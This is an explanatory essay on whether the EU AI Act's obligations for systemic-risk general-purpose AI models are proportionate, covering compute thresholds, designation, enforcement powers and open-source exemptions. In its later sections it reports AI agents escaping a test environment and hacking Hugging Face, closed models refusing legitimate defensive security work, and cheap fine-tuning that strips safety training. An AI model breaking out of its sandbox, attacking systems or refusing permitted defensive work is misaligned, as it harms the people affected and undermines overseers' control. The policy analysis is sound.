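# Proportionality of the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

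## What does the AI Act ask of model providers, and what does proportionality require?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. Most of its rules concern AI systems, the finished products that people use, and depend on what a system is for. For example, the Act imposes many duties for software that screens job applicants but almost none for spam filters. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Rules that depend on use fit these models badly, because the same model can write software, translate contracts and answer medical questions, and its developer cannot know in advance which of these a customer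 will want.

The legislature therefore created two tiers of obligations for models. Every provider of a GPAI model has a few documentation and copyright duties. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short), must also test these models, manage their risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

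Under the EU principle of proportionality, the legislature may not burden people or companies more than a measure's aim justifies. Companies, officials and academics disagree about whether the AI Act's two-tier regime meets that standard.

### Which models, which companies

Article 3(63), as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial online copy of the law, defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. The definition contains no number, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, has since supplied one. Its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. This threshold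 is only indicative, and the legal test remains generality and competence.

The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties as those based in it. The Act does not cover research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A business that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

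### The duties of every provider

The Commission publishes the consolidated Act online, one page per article, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four main duties:

- Write technical documentation on how the company trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, keep it current, and hand it over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers, or to national authorities.
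- Give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting notices by which rightsholders keep their works out of data mining.
- Publish a summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

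Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. These duties are mostly paperwork. Only the copyright policy affects how a company builds its model, and none of the duties requires a provider to make a model safer or withhold it from release.

### The added duties for systemic-risk models

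The AI Act defines "systemic risk" in Article 3(65), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page quotes in full. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

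The examples appear in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which have no binding force of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to obtain, models that find and exploit software vulnerabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and interference with critical infrastructure, as well as disinformation and harmful bias. The last two fit the definition poorly because they are hardly specific to the most advanced models. A small, cheap model can also produce false news or discriminatory text. This looseness matters legally because courts test a measure against its aim, and a wider aim makes it easier to show that the measure serves it.

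A model enters the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or if the Commission designates it. The provider's first added duty is to notify the Commission. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must do so within two weeks after the model meets the capability condition or it becomes clear that the model will, so the notice can be due during training, before there is a finished model to test. The provider may argue in the notice that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the tier. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. The Commission must also keep a public list of systemic-risk models.

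Article 55 adds the substantive duties, beginning with evaluation. Providers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" (*Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article). This includes documented adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to draw out dangerous behaviour.

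Providers must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. This is the most open-ended of the duties because Article 55 does not list measures or set a level of risk at which a provider may stop.

If a serious incident happens anyway, the provider must track it and report what it knows, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission and national authorities without undue delay, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* explains. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

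Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or who should run them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), a voluntary way to show compliance, provides much of that detail.

### Dates, powers and fines

All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's answers to frequent questions. The Commission could not enforce the duties until its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies in scope. During the first year, the AI Office held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission describes these as its "first tool of choice"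 and intends to continue them. Companies that build on somebody else's model can report suspected breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

If dialogue with a provider fails, the Commission can use progressively stronger powers. It can demand documents and information under *Article 91* of the AI Act. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code, if those documents and information do not settle whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request risk mitigation or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

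Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a young company with a turnover of €30 million could in theory be fined half a year's revenue. The Commission must take proportionality into account when it sets the amount.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, because late standards had made compliance more expensive than expected. It did not change the GPAI duties, dates, enforcement powers or fines described above. It did cap fines for somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies under the general penalty rules at the lower of the two possible figures,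 but this cap does not apply to fines under Article 101.

Two of its changes affect GPAI providers less directly. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a binding executive measure. It assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result, and the legislature notes that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The AI Office is also now the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. So in 2026 Parliament and Council eased burdens they thought excessive elsewhere in the Act but left this chapter's duties unchanged. That is weak evidence that they find those duties proportionate, since they could have left them unchanged without assessing them.

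### The three steps of proportionality

Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union provides that Union action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". The legislature claims that the AI Act meets this requirement. Recital 176 (Mishcon de Reya) uses the standard formula that the Act "does not go beyond what is necessary in order to achieve that objective", but gives no reasons. Recital 26 (European Commission) refers to a "proportionate and effective set of binding rules for AI systems", a phrase that does not cover models. Neither claim proves much, and *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) disputes both for the Act in general, arguing that important provisions depart from the risk-based approach that was supposed to prevent over-regulation.

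*The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* summarizes proportionality as the requirement that a measure be suitable, necessary and balanced. As a hypothetical example, suppose that e-bike batteries keep setting houses on fire, and the EU requires every battery type to pass a fire test in an independent laboratory before sale.

The rule is suitable if the test picks out batteries that would catch fire, even if it doesn't prevent every fire. It would fail this step if nearly all the fires started in cheap chargers. It would also fail if it covered batteries sold in shops but exempted identical ones sold online, because a measure must pursue its aim consistently.

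A rule is necessary only if no less burdensome alternative would serve its aim equally well. Manufacturers offer to run the test themselves at a third of the cost. If their own tests would catch just as many dangerous batteries, the laboratory rule is unnecessary and therefore disproportionate. If their tests would miss a fifth of them, the laboratory rule passes this step, however much cheaper self-testing is, because self-testing would not serve the aim equally well.

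The last step, balancing, weighs a measure's benefits against its burdens. A required battery test that adds €5 to the price and prevents hundreds of house fires a year passes easily. If the test instead added €300 and prevented only two scorched garages, it would fail, even if nothing milder would work as well.

### How strictly the courts look

EU courts apply the proportionality test leniently when the legislature has made political or economic choices that rest on complex assessments, although the test is demanding on paper. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on growth hormones in livestock, the Court of Justice held that it would strike down a measure based on such choices only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim.

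The Court gives expert institutions similar discretion. *Gauweiler* (2015) concerned a European Central Bank plan to buy the bonds of member states in financial trouble. Because the bank had to make technical choices and uncertain forecasts, the Court allowed it broad discretion and looked only for manifest errors. In return, the bank had to examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially and give adequate reasons. The Court applied the same approach to a larger bond-buying programme in *Weiss* (2018). Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow that judgment in 2020, objecting that the balancing step was missing because nobody had properly weighed the programme's economic side effects.

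The Court's deference to the legislature has limits. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court struck down a directive on storing everybody's phone and internet records because the serious intrusion into private life narrowed the legislature's discretion. But an AI company would mostly rely on its freedom to conduct a business, which the Court lets the legislature restrict fairly freely.

A challenger would probably do better to attack the evidence behind the law. When the Court upheld price caps on mobile roaming in *Vodafone* (2010), it pointed to the Commission's detailed impact assessment. The GPAI chapter has no comparable assessment because Parliament and Council added it during negotiations, after the Commission had published its proposal and impact assessment in April 2021. The lack of an assessment does not necessarily invalidate a law. In a 2019 case that the Czech Republic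 brought over firearms rules, the Court accepted a law without one because the legislature had enough other information.

The precautionary principle gives regulators further discretion. In 1998, the Court upheld the export ban on British beef imposed during the BSE crisis, holding that institutions may protect health before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. In *Pfizer* (2002), a case about an antibiotic in animal feed, the General Court, the EU's lower court, held that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough and that regulators need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. In the battery example, the EU could act against a new battery type after cells had ignited in a laboratory and before any house had burned, but not merely because somebody could imagine a fire. Precaution lowers the proof that suitability and necessity require, but the balancing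 step still applies, and the authorities must revisit the measure as evidence comes in. The courts developed the principle mainly for health and the environment, so it should apply more readily to biological weapons than to harm to democratic debate.

### Three places where the principle applies

Complaints about proportionality can have three different targets, and the standard of review differs between them.

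One kind of challenge targets the legislature's own choices, such as the compute threshold or the decision to require evaluations at all. The lenient standard of *Fedesa* applies here, so a challenger has to show something close to an obvious mistake.

Proportionality also applies to enforcement, where the Commission must justify each decision on the facts of the case. Several of its powers have a proportionality test built in. It can request information for its scientific panel only where access is "necessary and proportionate", and it can demand mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The power to have a model withdrawn or recalled carries only the general condition "where necessary and appropriate", so the limits on it must come mostly from the principle of proportionality itself. The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so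 it can cancel, reduce or increase them without deferring to the Commission.

Proportionality also applies to the choice of measures for a single provider, including which tests to run, how thorough they should be, and how often to run them. Even if the Act is lawful, a demand made of one company under it can be excessive, and the company can successfully challenge that demand without contesting the Act itself.

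Nobody appears to have asked a court to review the GPAI chapter yet. The deadline for a direct action against the Act passed in autumn 2024, and a private company would have struggled to show standing. A provider can still contest a Commission decision against it, such as a designation or a fine, and argue that the underlying article is invalid. A national court can also refer the question of validity to the Court of Justice.

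## Is training compute a proportionate way to select the models?

The negotiators settled on training compute late. On 28 November 2023, eight days before the final round of talks began, the Spanish presidency of the Council sent the member states a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Under that text, a model would enter the heavier tier if it met either of two numerical thresholds. The law would presume high-impact capabilities in a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a significant impact on the EU market in a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

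The final Act kept only the compute threshold, at a tenth of the earlier figure. The criterion of 10,000 business users moved to Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating individual models. The change left two inconsistencies. Recital 111 still treats market reach as a separate ground for classification, although Article 51 no longer does. Article 51 also refers to an "impact equivalent to" the one set out in another of its clauses, but that clause now mentions only capabilities.

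The Act gives no reason for lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The most likely reason is that no existing model would have met the higher threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) finds four models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023 in the research group Epoch AI's database. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. When negotiators reached the deal, the Commission said that the lower threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Gemini.

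The compute threshold determines more of a provider's obligations than the Presidency had planned. The Presidency's text would have required every GPAI provider to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art protocols, but the final Act requires this only for systemic-risk models.

### The case for counting operations

The Act makes a modest case for using compute. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and training compute was "one of the relevant approximations" of capability when the law took effect. The recital therefore calls for an "initial threshold", which the Commission should adjust as technology changes and supplement with benchmarks. Thresholds should also be "strong predictors" of capability and risk. The recital does not use the word "proportionate" or make any argument about cost or ease of administration.

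Kumar and Manning, drawing on a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, describe compute as an initial filter that picks out models for further scrutiny. Compute correlates with capability and is easier to quantify than other inputs to a model. Developers can also estimate it before training ends, because they have to plan how many chips they need and for how long. Tests of a finished model come too late for this, and a provider may have to notify the Commission while training is still under way. A company far below the compute threshold needs only a short calculation to confirm that it is.

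The calculation for a typical language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure in Meta's paper. That is nearly four times the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

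DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released five months later, has 671 billion parameters, but only the 37 billion it uses for any one token count towards training compute. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Recital 111 also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which the formula leaves out, but these would have had to triple the total for the model to reach the threshold. In DeepSeek's technical report, the base version of V3 beat that of Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, even though only the Llama model exceeds the threshold and falls in the heavier tier.

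### Ways in and out of the tier

One such error does not make a filter disproportionate if the law has a good way to correct it. The Act has one correction for models wrongly included and another for models wrongly left out.

A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, similarly presumes that a company above certain financial and user thresholds is a "gatekeeper", and it allows objections in nearly the same words. Practice under that law suggests that such objections can succeed, but only in limited cases. In 2023 the Commission accepted objections concerning Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. It rejected ByteDance's objection concerning TikTok, and the General Court upheld that decision in 2024. By analogy, a provider that used 2 × 10^25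 FLOP to train a mediocre model should have a fair chance of success, since the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data, the results of capability tests, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. Designation depends on someone noticing the model, and it is slower than a presumption because the Commission must build a case for each model and defend it in court if the provider sues.

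Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. A company adapting Llama 3.1 405B could therefore use almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the systemic-risk threshold, before this rule applied.

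The one-third rule is a sensible test of who has in effect built a new model. It spares practically every business that adapts a model to its own needs, and a milder rule is hard to imagine. But it also spares anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, which takes very little compute, so it is a poor test of who has made an existing model more dangerous.

### Does the line catch too many models?

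The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows as chips improve and companies spend more. Epoch AI counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and Kumar and Manning estimated the number at the end of 2028.

The forecast starts with the total computing power available for AI, which it projects will grow about 4.1-fold a year, an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with admittedly subjective weights. It assumes that 40% of the total will go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. It then divides this training compute among models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used roughly 90% of training compute. Running the simulation 1,000 times with varied assumptions gave a range of outcomes.

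| | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

*Median forecasts by Kumar and Manning, with 90% intervals in brackets.*

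These counts are not forecasts of how many models the AI Act will cover, because some of the models will never reach the EU market, and some generate only images or video and may not count as general-purpose. But the database includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. Kumar and Manning checked their method by using it to estimate the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every true value fell within the 90% intervals. This supports the method less than a test on new data would, because they had fitted it to data from the same years.

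The last column shows that a threshold tied to the largest training run would catch about 15 new models each year. Under the fixed threshold, the medians imply about 48 new models in 2028, so about two thirds of them would be trained with less than a tenth of the compute of the largest. Few of those are likely to match "the most advanced" models, as the Act's definition requires. Most of the new models would then have to leave the category through a procedure meant for exceptions.

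This is the best argument for a higher threshold, which parts of the industry want. In 2023, a handful of leading models exceeded the current threshold. By 2028, most models above it would trail the leaders, and their providers would bear the same duties for less public benefit. The regulator would also have to divide its limited staff among more models. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for every two models in the median forecast for the end of 2026.

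But the companies above the threshold have substantial resources. In February 2025 the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, passed on a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and was not a 10^26 FLOP model. A moving threshold also has a drawback, because a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. Kumar and Manning argue that a moving threshold suits risks that depend on a model's distance from the frontier, while a fixed threshold suits risks that depend on what the model can do.

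CERRE, a Brussels think tank, raises a different objection, that a compute threshold is not technologically neutral. EU legislators generally try to avoid rules that favour one technique over another, and the Presidency described its own approach to general-purpose models as "technology-neutral" in its paper. Counting operations does favour some techniques, because a company that reaches a given capability with more chips enters the heavier tier, while one that uses better data or a design like DeepSeek's may not.

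Legally, this is an objection about consistency, and the Court of Justice tends to give the legislature leeway on that. In *Arcelor* (2008), it upheld an emissions trading scheme that covered steelmakers but left out the chemical and aluminium industries, because the legislature could introduce a new scheme step by step, on objective criteria, and keep it manageable. Training compute is also an objective criterion. But the Court relied partly on the legislature's commitment to review the scheme, so the argument weakens if the Commission leaves the compute threshold unchanged for years.

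### Does it miss models that matter?

The 10^25 FLOP threshold may miss capable models mainly because training is becoming more efficient. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train in December 2023 would have taken less than 10^25 by mid-2025.

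A provider can also stay below the threshold on purpose. One way is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. If a model with 400 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of training text, at two operations per parameter per token, that takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including those, takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is about a quarter of the threshold, although the student gains some of the abilities of a teacher whose training may have taken far more compute. Under Recital 111, generating the synthetic text counts toward the total, but it is unclear whether the teacher's own training does. Another way is to let a model reason for longer when people use it, which improves its answers without adding to its training compute.

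Specialised models are a harder case. The largest version of ESM3, a protein-design model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. Biological weapons are among the first risks that the recitals mention, which makes the 2026 proposals to designate ESM3 appealing. However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. A protein model may be dangerous without being general-purpose, in which case lowering the compute threshold would not bring it under the rules, because the whole chapter covers only general-purpose models.

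On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on X that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Some took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and concluded that compute predicts the pace of progress less well than outsiders assume. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN pointed out that the figure includes the training that follows the initial run. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the very largest Claude models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

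Outsiders cannot check the number, because laboratories keep their training compute secret. Still, McCandlish was arguing for a rule that would burden Anthropic. The company had backed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

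This undermines the case for raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, since that would remove the presumption from models at the frontier. It does not show that any leading model falls below the current threshold of 10^25, because a model can use much less than 10^26 FLOP and still exceed it. But the margin is at most a factor of ten for most of the year's Claude models, and better algorithms are shrinking it.

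### Would a milder rule work as well?

For the necessity step, the obvious alternative to a compute threshold is to test capabilities directly. *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk) makes high-impact capabilities the legal criterion, which regulators are to assess with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". If such tests were the only way to select models, however, they would burden most companies more, because every provider of a GPAI model would have to test for dangerous capabilities just to learn whether its model belonged in the tier. The results would also arrive late, after training.

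User numbers are easy to collect, but they also become available late, and they measure the wrong thing for some of the worst risks, such as a biological attack, which needs only one user. Nobody has to register to run an open-weight model on their own machines, so a popular one might have very few registered business users. User numbers work better as one consideration in designation, which is how the Act now uses them.

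California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) offers a working alternative that uses revenue as well as training compute. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, the heaviest duties fall on those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers with less revenue must still publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model.

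The revenue test has an advantage at the balancing step because it spares the companies least able to afford the largest costs. But a laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything, and its lack of revenue does not make its model less dangerous. A rule that exempted such a laboratory would be less restrictive but also less effective, so the necessity step does not require the EU to adopt a revenue test.

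One incident may show a weakness in the compute half of the Californian rule. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blames the reliance on 10^26 FLOP. The state could equally have been referring to the amount of harm an incident must cause before a company has to report it, so the case is only suggestive. In November, the recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) called for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow.

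A stronger alternative to the present rule would keep 10^25 FLOP as the trigger for notification but let providers routinely leave the tier by showing, on a standard set of tests, that their model fell clearly short of the most advanced ones. The leading models would stay in the tier, while providers of weaker models would complete one round of testing instead of the full set of duties. This routine exit would fit the defence of compute as a first filter better than the current exit does. But benchmarks go out of date quickly, and providers would have every reason to make their models look mediocre on them. Under the lenient standard of *Fedesa*, those doubts about the alternative are probably enough for a court to uphold Article 51 itself.

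### Where the Commission's review stands

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the threshold, and adding benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which can be extended by another three. California's procedure has stricter dates but takes longer to produce a result. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. But only the state legislature can adopt the changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

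The EU's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, and the Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act on it by early December. The AI Office is at least gathering relevant evidence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Office presented the Act's advisory forum with a survey of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

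Changing the compute threshold alone would not solve the problem, because Article 51(3) lists two reasons to amend it, algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency, that call for opposite changes. More efficient hardware makes computing cheaper and so brings unremarkable models above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, but better algorithms allow highly capable models to stay below it, which is a reason to lower it. Benchmarks could address both errors, and the Commission already has the power to add them. If it does not, a provider that is refused permission to take an unremarkable model out of the systemic-risk tier will have a stronger case against that refusal than any company has today against the threshold itself.

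## Why do open-source models escape some duties but not the heavier ones?

Article 53(2) of the AI Act waives the two documentation duties for free and open-source models, and Article 54(6) exempts their providers based outside the EU from appointing an EU representative. All providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

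The Act uses "open source" more narrowly than most people do. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but its provider qualifies for the exemptions only if the licence is permissive enough, the model costs nothing, and certain information about it is public.

### Why openness replaces some of the paperwork

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two reasons for the exemptions, both drawn from recital 102. The first is that open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. The second is that a provider that publishes a model's parameters, architecture and usage information is already largely transparent, so requiring it to document the model again would add work for little gain. In a proportionality analysis, the second reason is a necessity argument, because open release achieves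 much the same end with less burden.

The argument works well for the information owed to downstream companies. The usage information that an open-source provider publishes must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product. This is most of what a downstream company needs, and the company can also test the model on its own machines.

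The justification for the exemption is weaker for the technical documentation. Annex XI of the Act requires it to include the training process, training compute, evaluation results and energy consumption, and nobody can read these off published weights. The AI Office therefore loses some information, including the training compute, which would show how close a model is to the compute threshold. It can still ask for what it needs to check compliance, which is probably enough when most open models are small.

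Only the wish to encourage open development supports the third exemption, which waives the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. Transparency does not justify it, because publishing a model's weights does not give the AI Office somebody in the EU to deal with. The exemption also makes the remaining duties harder to enforce abroad. It is still defensible for a volunteer project with no income, which might otherwise spend more on a representative than on the duties themselves.

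Open developers can be as secretive as anyone else about the matters the two remaining duties cover. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives Mistral, a Paris company that has released open-weight models since 2023, a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data, and quotes the company's statement "We do not communicate on our training datasets". A rightsholder cannot tell from the weights whether Mistral used a particular archive.

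### The conditions, applied to three cases

Under the guidelines, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The provider may require users to give credit and to distribute modified versions under comparable terms. It may verify users for security reasons if it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

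Suppose a university trains a language model with 8 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the 10^23 FLOP threshold in the Commission's indicative test for a GPAI model. If the university publishes the weights, the architecture and proper usage information under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, it qualifies for the open-source exemptions and needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. If it restricts the model to research use, perhaps out of caution, it loses the exemptions. Many academic projects have none of these duties, because the Commission raised its proposed threshold to the current level after finding that its smaller example models came from non-commercial researchers.

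Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) almost certainly fails to qualify for the open-source exemption, because it withholds all rights from companies with a monthly revenue above $20 million. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms do not mention revenue, but they include separate licences for commercial use and limits based on the number of users. The latter rule out Meta's Llama licences, which have a cap of 700 million monthly users. The allowance for safety restrictions does not cover a revenue cap, because the cap protects the provider's sales.

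The transparency argument does not explain that result well, since the weights are just as public as the university's. The other reason for the exemptions explains it better. A model that large companies are not allowed to use contributes less to the wider economy, and a provider that hopes to sell to those companies can include the cost of documentation in its price. The extra burden is also modest for a company with commercial customers. Mistral, for example, already offers a documentation file for its Large 3 model on its legal pages.

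A company that gives a model away and sells something alongside it keeps the exemptions if the purchase is optional, even if it sells a premium version with more features. It loses them if the model runs only on the company's own paid or advertising-funded website, or does not work without paid support. Requiring users to hand over personal data counts as charging them, unless the data are used only for the model's security.

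The exemption depends on how open a model is, regardless of what its provider can afford. A cloud company with billions in revenue can qualify by giving a model away to attract customers, while a start-up that charges only large companies cannot. This makes the exemption hard to justify as relief for providers with fewer resources, but it fits the aim of rewarding openness.

### Why the exemptions stop at systemic risk

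Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104* states that an open licence is not "a sufficient reason to exclude compliance" for a systemic-risk model. Published weights can replace a description of the model, but not a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, or a fix if it does. Open models with systemic risk also lose their exemption from the documentation duties. There is a good reason to require the technical file, because the AI Office needs records of the provider's tests to supervise them. The case for requiring providers to give information to downstream companies is weaker, since a company can examine a large open model much as it can a small one.

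Open release also creates its own danger, because nobody can undo it. In June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, as saying that with public weights "it's impossible to cut off access". Stock meant this as a selling point for hospitals and banks, but it also makes the Commission's power to order a recall nearly useless once people have downloaded a model.

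Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen and colleagues did so for Meta's model with one graphics processor and less than $200. Mistral reports that its flagship model, Large 4, refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but this figure applies to the model as released and is little evidence of how a copy would behave after somebody retrained it to comply. Open models can have the skills needed to carry out such requests. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

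Yet the same openness also helps defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's staff first tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. The staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mistral notes that some leading closed models score near zero on a test of reproducing and patching software flaws because they refuse the tasks. Independent researchers can also study open weights without the developer's permission and find faults that the developer missed or did not disclose.

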